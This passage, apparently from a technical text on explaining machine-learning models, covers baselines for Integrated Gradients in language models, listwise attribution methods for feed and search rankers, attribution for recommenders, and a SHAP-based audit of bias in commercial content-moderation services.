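Language models represent each token by an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. The model's output has a slope with respect to each of these numbers, but not with respect to a word itself, because there is nothing halfway between "stupid" and no word at all. Integrated Gradients moves the embeddings of all the tokens from their baseline values to their actual values at the same time, which gives an attribution for every number in every embedding. Sanyal and Ren (2021) explain in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions over its embedding. If the software has split a word into several tokens, Aghababaei and colleagues add up the tokens' attributions as well. In their example, "unmotivated" consisted of three tokens.

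Adding attributions together preserves completeness, but some ways of simplifying them for display do not. To make their highlighted texts easier to read, Aghababaei and colleagues set attributions to zero if they pointed against the overall score, and hid those below the average. If a platform did this for a removed post, the person who wrote it would not see which words had lowered the score, and the remaining attributions would no longer sum to the difference between the post's score and the baseline's.

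Word attributions can expose unintended patterns a model has learned. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the attributions showed that the model was using "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### Choosing a baseline for text

Researchers have tried at least four baselines for embeddings:

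- Zero: every number in the embedding is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this because, they argue, training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that it does not correspond to any valid text.
- Mask: the embedding of the placeholder that some models learn to replace with a suitable word during training.
- Padding: the embedding of the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long.
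- Mean: the average of all the embeddings in the model's vocabulary.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token as the baseline. Models do not learn a meaning for padding, so its embedding could happen to be close to that of a real word, whereas the mask has replaced all kinds of words during training. In tests on film reviews with BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa sentiment models, Integrated Gradients did much better with the mask than with padding.

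Aghababaei and colleagues found the opposite. They used a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals, and tested it on tweets, film reviews and women's accounts of verbal aggression. The choice of baseline made little difference overall, but the mask baseline was consistently the worst and the other three were about equally good. They chose the zero baseline, mainly because the model's output for it was usually closest to zero. Both teams used models that had learned from masked text, so that training does not explain the disagreement. Their tasks and tests differed, and the test results also depend on how words are removed. A team explaining a moderation model would do better to compare baselines on that model than to copy either recommendation.

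*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as the baseline for a model that learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. Many language models learn by predicting the next token instead, so they have no mask. The paper argues that these models have no comparable baseline, because they never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

A baseline that looks empty may also produce a substantial output. Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that an object-detection model still outputs boxes and class scores for an all-black image. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself.

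The choice of baseline can matter more for images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, tested three baselines on 500 photographs with one image classifier. Their quality score compares how the classifier's confidence changes when pixels are added and removed in order of attribution. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The baseline can therefore nearly double the score, but these results come from images, and text has no obvious equivalent of blurring. The researchers' own method, which follows a different path, beat Integrated Gradients on photographs but at its standard setting did worse in three of four tests on text.

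### Points that are not text

The points on the line between two sensible inputs may not be sensible inputs themselves. A point halfway between the embedding of "stupid" and the mask usually matches no word, and the model has never had to process it. Sarpong and Commey describe the same problem for inputs in general, which is that training has not constrained the slopes the method adds up outside the training data.

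Sanyal and Ren tried to keep the path close to real words. At each step, their discretised version picks a suitable word from the current word's neighbours. It then adjusts that word's embedding so that every number keeps moving in one direction, from the original word towards the baseline. This preserves completeness. With padding as the baseline, the method beat Integrated Gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask as the baseline, ordinary Integrated Gradients did better. Choosing a suitable baseline may therefore matter more than staying close to real words.

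Enguehard was more concerned about whole sentences, because moving all the words at once can create points on the path that represent sentences with a different meaning or none. The sequential method moves one word at a time from the mask to its actual embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. It scored better than Integrated Gradients in most of Enguehard's tests, but its attributions no longer add up to the difference between the scores of the full text and a fully masked one. In the running example, moving toxicity alone, with reports at 1, gives it 0.6, and moving reports alone, with toxicity at 1, gives them 0.4. The total is 1.0 instead of 0.7 because the method counts the interaction twice.

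A simpler calculation, without gradients, gives the same ranking as the sequential method. When only one word moves, the fundamental theorem of calculus makes its attribution, before rescaling, equal to the change in output between the masked word and the actual word. Running the model once more for each word, with that word masked, would give the same number. This helps explain why the method does well in tests that mask words and measure the change. Aghababaei and colleagues, who used zero as the baseline, found an improvement only on very short texts, and the method took about ten times as long as Integrated Gradients.

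### Averaging over many baselines

An engineer can also compute Integrated Gradients from many baselines and average the results. This method, called Expected Gradients, usually takes its baselines from the data. According to *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), it reduces the dependence on any single baseline and makes attributions more stable. Completeness still holds, but the attributions now sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines.

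As with SHAP's background data, someone has to decide which posts belong in the sample and how often each kind appears. If the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) appear equally often, the removed post's toxicity gets 0.25, the average of 0.5 from the first and 0 from the second, which matches neither result. If nine in ten baselines were (1, 0), equally toxic posts without reports, toxicity would get only 0.05.

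The right sample depends on the question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains a model that detects tumours in tissue images, reports that baselines drawn from the whole dataset can be uninformative when they belong to the same class as the input. To explain a positive result, it uses patches from tumour-free slides as baselines. Likewise, if an author asks why their post was removed when others stayed up, a platform could compare it only with posts that stayed up.

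Using real posts as baselines is easier with a table of features than with text. Every post has a toxicity estimate and a report rate, so the software can move each from its baseline value to its actual value. The fifth word of one post doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another, and the posts may differ in length. Real baseline posts make both ends of the path meaningful, but a word's attribution can then depend on which unrelated word happened to be in the same position.

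## How can an attribution explain a position in a list?

A pointwise attribution explains one item's score without looking at the other items. It can be exactly right about the score and still mislead someone who wants to know why a post appears below another. Consider a feed ranker with two features, both running from 0 to 1: how fresh a post is and how much affinity the reader has with its author. Its formula is

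score = 5 × freshness + 2 × affinity

The baseline has freshness 0.2 and affinity 0.5, so it scores 2. Post A has freshness 1 and affinity 0.4 and scores 5.8. Post B has freshness 1 and affinity 0.9 and scores 6.8. Because the score is a simple sum, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree, and both give A +4.0 for freshness and −0.2 for affinity. Affinity is the only reason A is below B, since the two posts are equally fresh, but A's attributions make it look negligible.

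The attributions are correct, but they compare A with the baseline, and A's author wants a comparison with B. A pairwise attribution provides this by dividing the difference between the two posts' scores among the features. B's attributions are +4.0 for freshness and +0.8 for affinity. Subtracting them from A's leaves 0 for freshness and −1.0 for affinity, so affinity accounts for the whole gap. Because Shapley values are linear, this subtraction works for any model, as long as interventional SHAP uses the same background data for both posts. Using B as the baseline for A gives the same answer here, but it can give a different one if the features interact.

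### Masking every item at once

A feed contains many pairs, and someone may want to explain the order of the whole list or the position of one post in it. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, developed a listwise attribution for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Choose which features count as present, and draw one item from the background data.
2. In every item on the list, replace the absent features with the background item's values.
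3. Rank the altered items with the original model.
4. Reduce the new ranking to a single number.
5. Use that number as the value function, and let ordinary SHAP software repeat the process for other sets of features and other background items.

Step 2 makes the method listwise. If every post has the same affinity, the new ranking depends only on the remaining features.

For step 4, Heuss and colleagues mostly use Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order as in the original list minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for an identical list and −1 for a reversed one. To see the method at work, add a post C with freshness 0.5 and affinity 0.8, and use the baseline as the only background item. If a tied pair counts as zero, the four possible sets of features give:

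| Features present | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 | all tied | 0 |
| Freshness | 6 | 6 | 3.5 | A and B tied, then C | 0.67 |
| Affinity | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | B, C, A | 0.33 |
| Both | 5.8 | 6.8 | 4.1 | B, A, C | 1 |

Freshness raises tau by 0.67 whether it is added before or after affinity, and affinity raises tau by 0.33 in either order, so those are their Shapley values. If the list contained only A and B, the Shapley values would be 0 for freshness and 1 for affinity.

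Other choices in step 4 explain other aspects of the list. To explain the top k items, Heuss and colleagues suggest computing tau only from pairs that include one of them. To explain one item's position, they suggest measuring how far the item moves from its original rank. That distance has no direction, so it shows which features hold a post in place but not whether they push it up or down. Using the rank itself avoids this problem. With ties sharing the average rank, A is at 2 with neither feature, 1.5 with freshness, 3 with affinity and 2 with both. The results for the same three posts are:

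| What is explained | Freshness | Affinity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | +4.0 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| A's score minus B's | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Order of the whole list (tau) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Order of pairs that include the top post | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A's rank (negative means higher up) | −0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |

Freshness matters more for the list as a whole because it keeps C at the bottom. Affinity matters more for the top post because it separates B from A. The total for A's rank is 0 because A is in the middle of the list, where an item with no distinguishing features would also rank on average.

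The result also depends on whether the software alters every post or only the one being explained. Suppose B and C keep their actual scores and only A's features change. A is second whenever its actual freshness is present and third otherwise, so freshness gets −1 and affinity gets 0. This compares A's position with that of a baseline post in the same feed, whereas altering every post shows what the feed would look like if the ranker ignored a feature. Whoever posted A might reasonably ask about either, and the explanation should make clear which one it covers.

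Ties need careful handling. When no features are present, every post on the list is identical, so the starting value of tau depends on how the software handles ties. If it leaves tied posts in the order it received them, and that happens to be the original ranking, tau starts at 1 instead of 0. The attributions for the whole list then become +0.33 for freshness and −0.33 for affinity, so affinity appears to work against the order it helped to produce.

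Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues developed *ShaRP* (2024) in parallel, and Heuss and colleagues describe it as similar. *ShaRP* applies Shapley values to rankings and to preferences between items, and the analyst can choose whether to explain an item's score, its rank or its presence in the top k. Rank and presence in the top k change in jumps, so Integrated Gradients would assign zero to every feature, as it did for the removal decision. The nearest substitute is the difference between two scores, which changes smoothly.

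### A hiring model and two search datasets

Heuss and colleagues first tried RankingSHAP on an invented hiring model with known biases. The model adds up a candidate's skills, experience and grades, with grades adjusted for their university's grading scheme. It then multiplies the total by 0.7 for graduates of one university, and by 0.1 for anyone who does not meet the job requirements, unless they went to a favoured university. The researchers ranked five short lists of candidates and compared RankingSHAP with pointwise SHAP and with a greedy method that selects up to two features.

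On one list, all the candidates met the requirements. Pointwise SHAP still gave this feature a high attribution because it had raised everyone's score. RankingSHAP gave it almost none because it could not affect the order. The freshness example showed the same problem, but here the mistake could matter because a rejected candidate would wrongly conclude that the requirements were decisive, when every rival had met them too.

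Another list included a graduate of the penalised university who had the best record. The candidate's total was 2.27 before the penalty and 1.59 after it, below two rivals with 2.18 and 1.67. Only RankingSHAP gave the university a higher attribution for this list than for an ordinary one. But it also did so for a list of candidates from several countries, where the meaning of a grade depended on the university. A high attribution for the university could therefore indicate discrimination or a legitimate adjustment. Heuss and colleagues recommend comparing the attributions for different lists and investigating the unusual ones. This seems right, but an investigator would still need to look at the candidates to distinguish discrimination from a legitimate adjustment.

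The researchers also used two public datasets of web searches, in which each row describes a query and a document. MQ2008 has 800 queries and 46 features, and MSLR-10k has 10,000 queries and 136 features. For each dataset they trained a tree ensemble to rank the documents. They then estimated Shapley values for Kendall's tau from 65,536 samples, treated these as the correct answer, and measured how far each method's ranking of the features differed from it. In the 2024 preprint, the average errors, in places, were:

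| Method | MQ2008, top 3 features | MQ2008, all features | MSLR-10k, top 3 features | MSLR-10k, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 26.4 |
| RankLIME (average over documents) | 1.2 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 36.8 |
| Pointwise SHAP | 2.7 | 8.4 | 24.1 | 33.3 |
| Random | 21.1 | 15.3 | 66.9 | 45.3 |

RankLIME is a listwise version of LIME. The pointwise SHAP figures average the attributions of the top five documents. Pointwise SHAP often found roughly the right features on MQ2008, but on MSLR-10k it ranked the top three features about 24 places off. RankingSHAP was accurate for the most important features but much less so for the rest, so the difference between a feature ranked 60th and one ranked 80th may mean little.

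The comparison gives RankingSHAP an advantage, because the "correct" answer is a more precise estimate of the same quantity RankingSHAP estimates. It is good evidence that an average of pointwise attributions is a poor substitute for a listwise one, but not that Kendall's tau captures what a user or an auditor wants to know. The version published at the SIGIR conference, *RankingSHAP* (2025), describes its two evaluation schemes as measures of correctness and completeness, where completeness means how much of the decision an explanation covers, not whether the attributions add up.

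Pointwise methods also have trouble with the simpler task of explaining scores. *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* tested several of them, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on both of these datasets and one from Yahoo. The rankers were trained with LambdaMART, a common method for tree ensembles. None of the explanation methods was consistently faithful across measures and datasets.

### RankSHAP and the value of a good ranking

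Kendall's tau treats all pairs alike. Swapping the posts in positions 1 and 2 costs as much as swapping those in positions 99 and 100, although few readers would ever notice the second swap. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, in *RankSHAP*, use measures of ranking quality instead, which give more weight to the top of the list. They begin with two requirements: the measure must respond to how relevant the items are and to where they appear. They prove that a measure meets both if and only if it has the form

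Σⱼ g(relⱼ) × h(j)

where relⱼ is the relevance of the item in position j. The gain g never falls as relevance rises, and the discount h never rises further down the list. The best-known member of this family is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Its discount is usually 1 / log₂(j + 1), which is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. It divides the sum by the highest value that any order of the same items could achieve, so a perfect ranking gets 1.

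RankSHAP uses such a measure as the value function. Chowdhury and colleagues restate four Shapley axioms for rankings (rank-efficiency, rank-missingness, rank-symmetry and rank-monotonicity) and show that only the Shapley value of the chosen measure satisfies all four. To keep the computation manageable, they estimate this value with a version of KernelSHAP based on NDCG.

The RankSHAP paper tests the method on MS MARCO and Robust04, two collections of search queries and texts. Its main measure is fidelity, or how well the attributions recover the original ranking. RankSHAP beat competing methods by 25.78 per cent on fidelity and by 19.68 per cent on a weighted version. Its fidelity fell by 20 per cent when the lists grew from 10 to 20 documents, and by another 14.6 per cent between 20 and 100. Fidelity was highest for BM25, a traditional formula based on word counts and the ranker that least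 needs explaining, and 13 to 15 per cent lower for rankers built on the neural models BERT and T5.

Chowdhury and colleagues also asked people to use the attributions to reorder passages and to guess the query. The correlation between people's order and the ranker's was 0.56 for RankSHAP, 0.52 for RankingSHAP and 0.23 for random attributions. The similarity between the guessed and real queries was 0.69, 0.58 and 0.30, respectively. The gap between the two Shapley methods in the reordering task is much smaller than the headline gain in fidelity might suggest.

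### Does RankingSHAP satisfy the Shapley axioms?

Heuss and colleagues write that RankingSHAP inherits SHAP's axioms. Chowdhury and colleagues list it as satisfying only one of their four axioms, symmetry. The two claims concern different value functions, so they do not contradict each other.

In the example with three posts, the attributions for tau are 0.67 and 0.33. They add up to 1, which is the difference between tau with both features and tau with neither, so efficiency holds. It would hold for any number that step 4 produced, because Shapley's theorem places no conditions on what the payoff means. Heuss and colleagues are right in this sense, apart from the sampling error of any approximation.

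Chowdhury and colleagues require the axioms to hold for a measure in their family, and Kendall's tau does not belong to it. With three items, swapping the first two lowers tau by the same amount as swapping the last two, and reversing the list lowers it by three times that amount. A sum of gains times discounts cannot reproduce this pattern, because if each swap lowers the sum by one unit, reversing the list must lower it by at least four. Attributions for tau therefore cannot be expected to add up to a change in NDCG.

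The two teams disagree about the axioms partly because they describe RankingSHAP's calculation differently. In their comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues say RankingSHAP fits a simpler ranker and uses tau to compare its lists with the original model's. In Heuss and colleagues' algorithm, tau compares the model's rankings before and after masking, and KernelSHAP then processes the resulting number like any other output.

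Each method satisfies the axioms for its own value function, so the axioms can't show which value function is better. The choice should depend on the question. Tau suits questions about the order itself, such as whether a feature affects how a complete list of job candidates is sorted. NDCG suits questions about how a feature helps the ranker put good results near the top, but calculating it requires judgments of which results are good.

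### Where the relevance labels come from

Search datasets often include relevance labels from human judges. A social media feed usually has no such labels for most posts, so an engineer may infer them from the ranker's own scores. Inferring the labels this way changes what the attribution means, even though the formula stays the same.

Suppose the inferred labels for B, A and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the gain equals the label. The original list then has an NDCG of 1 by construction, because the ranker has supplied the answers to its own test. With ties averaged over the possible orders, NDCG is 0.81 with neither feature, 0.93 with freshness and 0.95 with affinity. Now suppose instead that a reader has labelled the posts and found only A relevant. The attributions become:

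| Value function | Freshness | Affinity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| NDCG, labels from the ranker's scores | 0.085 | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| NDCG, labels from the reader | 0.118 | −0.197 | −0.079 |

Switching from tau to NDCG makes affinity the larger contributor, because affinity keeps B at the top and NDCG gives the top position more weight. Replacing the inferred labels with the reader's labels has a more important effect, because affinity goes from looking helpful to having a negative attribution. It moves the only relevant post down.

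NDCG with inferred labels therefore measures agreement with the ranker, much as tau does, but gives more weight to the top of the list. Explaining that agreement is sensible if the question is why the feed has its present order. The result is not evidence that a feature improves the feed, since a feature that consistently promoted clickbait would get positive credit for keeping the clickbait where the ranker put it.

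### Choosing a reference for documents

Baselines cause as much trouble in search as elsewhere. In an early study of neural search models, Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019) used Deep SHAP to explain the relevance of a document to a query. Deep SHAP needs a reference input, and search has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image models. The reference could be an empty document, one made of common words, or another document from the collection. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the study found that attributions for the same query correlated poorly when the reference changed. An explanation that a document ranked high because it contained a particular word could therefore depend on a reference document that the searcher never saw.

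Listwise attribution is harder for text than for a table, where every item has the same columns and the software can mask affinity in every post at once. Two documents may share few words, and may express the same idea differently. Many newer rankers also compare embeddings of whole sentences or passages. Kim, Yoo and Kwak (2026), in *Listwise Explanation of Embedding-Based Rankings via Semantic Chunk Grouping*, argue that single words are too small a unit for such rankers. Their method, ChunkGroupSHAP, groups related chunks of text from different documents and treats each group as one feature. For example, masking a group on refund policies would alter every document that discusses refunds. As with grouped tokens in a single post, the choice of groups affects the attribution.

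### When the features are past interactions

Rankers such as X's take records of a user's past actions as input, rather than columns for freshness or affinity, so an attribution assigns a number to each past like, view or purchase. This makes one part of the listwise problem easier, because all the candidate posts share the same user history and removing one interaction affects every candidate. But most studies explain the score of a single recommended item. If liking a football video raises the scores of two football posts equally, it can have a large attribution for both without affecting which comes first.

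Integrated Gradients needs a baseline history, usually zero, but zero means different things in different models. Some models represent a user as a list with a 1 for each item the user has interacted with and a 0 for every other item. A list of zeros then represents a new user with no history, which the model could really encounter. Other models represent the history as a sequence of embeddings. Setting a hundred embeddings to zero leaves a hundred events of unknown content, and the model may still receive information about the position of each one. If the inputs describe a video directly, for example with its counts of clicks and likes, zero could mean a real video that nobody clicked on or liked.

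Even the new-user baseline has a drawback, which *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2026) sets out to fix. Integrated Gradients gives no credit to an item the user never watched, because its entry is 0 in both the baseline and the input. But a model may recommend *The Lion King* partly because the user has never watched a horror film. If the baseline is a real user who watched horror films, the entries for those films move from 1 to 0 along the path, and the absence of those films can receive credit.

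The SPINRec method samples several real users as baselines and computes Integrated Gradients from each. It scores the resulting explanations with a fidelity test, such as how much the recommendation weakens when the items ranked most important are removed from the user's history, and keeps the best one. Using more than about ten baselines brought little improvement.

The researchers tested SPINRec on three types of recommender, with data on films, music and Pinterest. One measure removes items from a user's history in order of attribution and records how often the recommended item stays in the top five, averaged over the removals. Lower values are better. On MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings, the values were:

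| Recommender | Integrated Gradients from zero | SPINRec |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.418 | 0.410 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.236 | 0.189 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.211 | 0.185 |

The improvement was tiny for matrix factorisation, the simplest of the three models, and larger for the two neural models. Barkan and colleagues explain this by the neural models' greater use of missing interactions. They may be right, but their tests do not examine this directly, because they can only remove films that are in the user's history. The gain must therefore come from a better ordering of the films the user did watch.

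SPINRec also has an advantage because it generates several explanations and keeps the one that scores best on the kind of test later used to evaluate it. A fairer comparison would give the other methods the same number of attempts. The selection has a drawback for users too. Each explanation compares them with a different person, chosen because the comparison tested well, and nobody would normally tell them who that person was or what that person had watched.

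When the four films that SPINRec ranked as most important were removed from a user's history, the recommended film stayed in the top five 91 per cent of the time with matrix factorisation and 69 per cent of the time with the variational autoencoder. The films named in a short explanation such as "recommended because you watched these films" may have contributed to the recommendation, but in most cases the user would have received it without them.

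### A benchmark for interaction histories

*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation Systems* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on models that read a user's history in order. One task used KuaiRand, a dataset from the video app Kuaishou, to predict whether a user would watch a video for at least 18 seconds, given a history of 100 or 1,000 interactions. The other used MovieLens-1M to predict the next film from a history of 200 interactions.

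One way to test an attribution is to remove the interactions it ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. But a model trained on complete histories may behave strangely when any interactions are missing, even unimportant ones. Pandey and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. They trained one on complete histories and used it to compute the attributions. They trained the other on histories in which each interaction had a 5 per cent chance of being replaced with zeros, so that its training included gaps.

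They sorted each history by attribution, split it into groups of 5 per cent and masked one group at a time. They then calculated the correlation between a group's average attribution and the second model's average prediction without that group. If the attributions are faithful, masking the highest group causes the largest fall, so the ideal correlation is −1. Some of the results were:

| Method | Model | KuaiRand, 100 interactions | KuaiRand, 1,000 interactions | MovieLens-1M |
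|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | convolutional network | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| GradientSHAP | convolutional network | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| KernelSHAP | convolutional network | −0.98 | −0.82 | −0.87 |
| LIME | convolutional network | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Attention Tracing | standard transformer | +0.93 | +0.18 | −0.95 |
| Grad-SAM | standard transformer | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.99 |

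Attention Tracing uses the weights a transformer applies when combining parts of its input, and Grad-SAM multiplies these weights by gradients. In the first result for Attention Tracing, the interactions it ranked highest were the ones that mattered least to the model's output. An engineer who showed users that model's raw attention weights as explanations would have told them almost the opposite of the truth. The same method did well on MovieLens, so success on one dataset doesn't guarantee success on another.

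Pandey and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods, particularly Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, are the most faithful. But the gradient-based methods in the table explained a convolutional network and the attention-based ones explained transformers, so part of the difference in scores could come from the models. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between baselines and the input. Here all its baselines were zero and it added no noise, so it estimated the same quantity as Integrated Gradients, using randomly placed steps. The gap between the two methods on MovieLens therefore probably reflects how each estimated that quantity more than any difference in principle.

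The experiment also used zeros as the baseline for the attributions, as the replacement for masked interactions and as the gaps in the second model's training. Using the same value throughout keeps the experiment clean, but the benchmark therefore cannot test whether zero was a sensible baseline. Because the correlation uses predictions averaged over all the test histories, a method could score close to −1 and still be wrong about many individual users.

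To get a single number for each interaction, the researchers took the length of its list of attributions, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If an interaction's embedding has two numbers with attributions of +0.3 and −0.4, their sum is −0.1, which means that the interaction lowered the prediction slightly, but their length is 0.5. Because the length is never negative, it can't show users whether an interaction encouraged or discouraged a recommendation. The lengths also don't add up to the change in the prediction, as the original attributions do.

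The benchmark also checked whether the methods simply favoured recent or popular items. On KuaiRand, Integrated Gradients spread importance fairly evenly over the history. On MovieLens, it put much more on the last few films, which makes sense when the task is to predict the next film. The importance scores from the faithful methods correlated at most weakly with popularity.

In a follow-up by much of the same team, *Explainability-Guided History Distillation for Efficient Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept only the interactions with the highest attributions and ran the unchanged model on the shortened history. This time they also applied Integrated Gradients to transformers. They measured ranking quality as a ratio to the quality with the full history, averaged over many shortened lengths. For SASRec, a transformer that predicts the next item, Integrated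 Gradients reached 1.18 on KuaiRand, compared with 0.94 for keeping the most recent interactions. Keeping the most recent interactions was slightly better on the two MovieLens datasets, with 0.97 against 0.96 on one and 1.00 against 0.98 on the other.

A value above 1 means the model did better with less information, presumably because the rest was noise. This is useful for a company that wants cheaper and more accurate recommendations, but it does not quite test whether the explanation is faithful. If the model relied on the discarded noise, a faithful explanation of its original recommendation would have to include that noise.

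### Stages outside the ranking model

Even a perfect listwise attribution covers only the posts that reached the ranker. Suppose post D, with freshness 1 and affinity 1, would score 7 and come first, but an earlier stage never retrieved it. D has no score to explain, and the attributions for A, B and C don't show that it is missing. On Facebook, a lightweight model selects about 500 posts for the later stages, so someone whose post was not selected would need an explanation of that model instead.

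Rules applied after scoring cause a similar problem. Suppose A and B have the same author, and the platform multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.6 to add variety. A's score falls from 5.8 to 3.48, below C's 4.1, and A drops to third place. An attribution of the ranker's output would still explain why A was second. X's feed has such a rule, so this could easily happen to an author who posts often.

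An engineer can include the rule by treating it and the ranker as one function. For each set of masked features, the engineer computes the scores, applies the rule and records A's final position. SHAP can handle this because it needs only inputs and outputs. But if authorship is not one of the features, SHAP divides the rule's effect between freshness and affinity. Running the list with and without the rule is simpler and clearer. A is second without it and third with it, so the rule moved A down one place.

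Including retrieval makes the explanation harder because masking features can also change which posts the system retrieves, so each set of features can produce a different list of candidates. Kendall's tau can't be calculated for a pair when one of the posts is absent, so the engineer has to choose another output, such as whether a post appears in the first twenty places. Every masked version also requires a new run of the whole system, and the available posts may have changed since the user opened the feed. To explain what that user saw, the platform would need a record of the candidates, scores and rules from that time.

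## What have attributions shown about moderation models?

SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can use it on commercial moderation services. Hartmann and colleagues did this in a 2024 audit of five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Jigsaw's Perspective API. They sent about five million queries in three experiments. In the first, they compared the services' verdicts with human labels. In the second, they swapped words that refer to different groups, and in the third, they used SHAP to look for the causes of errors.

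The services made different kinds of errors. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset with a lot of hate speech that contains no slurs, Perspective missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, Google's service missed 4 per cent of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged 76.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

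### What SHAP found in the errors

The researchers ran SHAP only on the posts from these two datasets that a service had misclassified. The software replaced words with the mask token of the language model BERT, sent the altered posts to the service and recorded the scores. This alone took more than a million queries, and Perspective and Microsoft's service needed two weeks of continuous requests. To rank words overall for each service, the researchers grouped similar words, such as "woman" and "women", and averaged the SHAP values in each group.

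"Gay" was among the top five contributors to wrongful flags for four of the five services on at least one dataset. Amazon's top five included "homosexuality". For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the top five were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians", and 26 of Google's top 50 tokens were identity terms. In the hateful posts that the services missed, SHAP showed that positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" had lowered the score.

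These rankings need some caution because a plain average does not account for how often a word occurs. A word with one large value can outrank a word that contributed to hundreds of errors, which may be why "penguin" is in OpenAI's top five for missed hate speech. The mask is also a questionable baseline for models that were not trained to use it, since they may process it as an odd string of characters in the middle of a sentence. The audit lists Google's service as a version of PaLM 2, which is not a BERT model, and some other vendors do not disclose what kind of model they use.

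Two of the researchers then read a random 5 per cent of the errors, 928 wrongful flags and 1,086 missed posts, and assigned each a reason. Some of the results, as percentages of each service's errors, were:

| Reason assigned | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wrongful flags* | | | | | |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16 | 12 | 35 | 9 | 16 |
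| Counter-speech (objecting to hate) | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hateful after all, in the coder's view | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| *Missed posts* | | | | | |
| Implicit hate | 23 | 19 | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Unfamiliar name for the target group | 15 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Positive words | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Not hateful, in the coder's view | 12 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 11 |

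Both coders independently labelled the same posts. Excluding posts that either coder marked as unsure, their agreement was 0.61 for wrongful flags and 0.59 for missed posts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences of a few percentage points between services therefore mean little, though Google's 35 per cent for descriptive posts stands out.

### Swapping one word for another

The second experiment tested how the services treated identity terms, without using SHAP. Hartmann and colleagues drew up 34 pairs of terms, each with a word for a marginalised group and a word for a dominant one, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian". They swapped the terms in otherwise identical sentences and compared the scores, using 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. For example, the average score across the services was 0.42 for "Being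 Muslim is fun" and 0.36 for "Being Christian is fun".

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people scored higher than their counterparts in every sample and for every service. The average difference was 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latinx people mostly scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people. The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, perhaps because the other words in a hateful sentence had already raised the score close to its maximum.

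The researchers expected Google's service to show a strong bias against Muslims because it had wrongly flagged so many harmless posts, but they did not find one in the swap test. They suggest that the service may have reacted to accompanying words, such as "Islam". This is not very convincing, since "Islam" is one of the 34 terms they swapped. A simpler possibility is that the service reacts to religion in general. SHAP ranked "christians" among Google's top five on HateXplain, and "mormon" and "hindu" among its top five on ToxiGen.

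Suppose a harmless sentence scores 0.7 with "Muslim", 0.7 with "Christian" and 0.2 with a mask in the same place. If no other word affects the score, SHAP attributes 0.5 to "Muslim", while the swap test finds no difference. Both results are correct, because SHAP compares the word with a mask and the swap test compares it with another religion. A service can therefore be oversensitive to "Muslim" without treating Muslims worse than Christians.

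The swap test is better evidence of unequal treatment. Most of its sentences are ones people could post, only one term differs, and the test directly measures how much that change moves the score. But it can only find bias against groups that someone has listed, and a higher score leads to a wrongful flag only if it crosses the threshold. Some swaps also change more than the group. One HateXplain post claims that Jews run the government, and swapping in "christians" removes an antisemitic stereotype, so a good classifier should lower the score.

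SHAP scores every word in a post, so it can identify words that few people would have thought to test, such as "lucky". A swap test can then check those words. For "gay", the two methods agree, and there is a strong case that these services overreacted to the word.

### What is missing when only errors are explained

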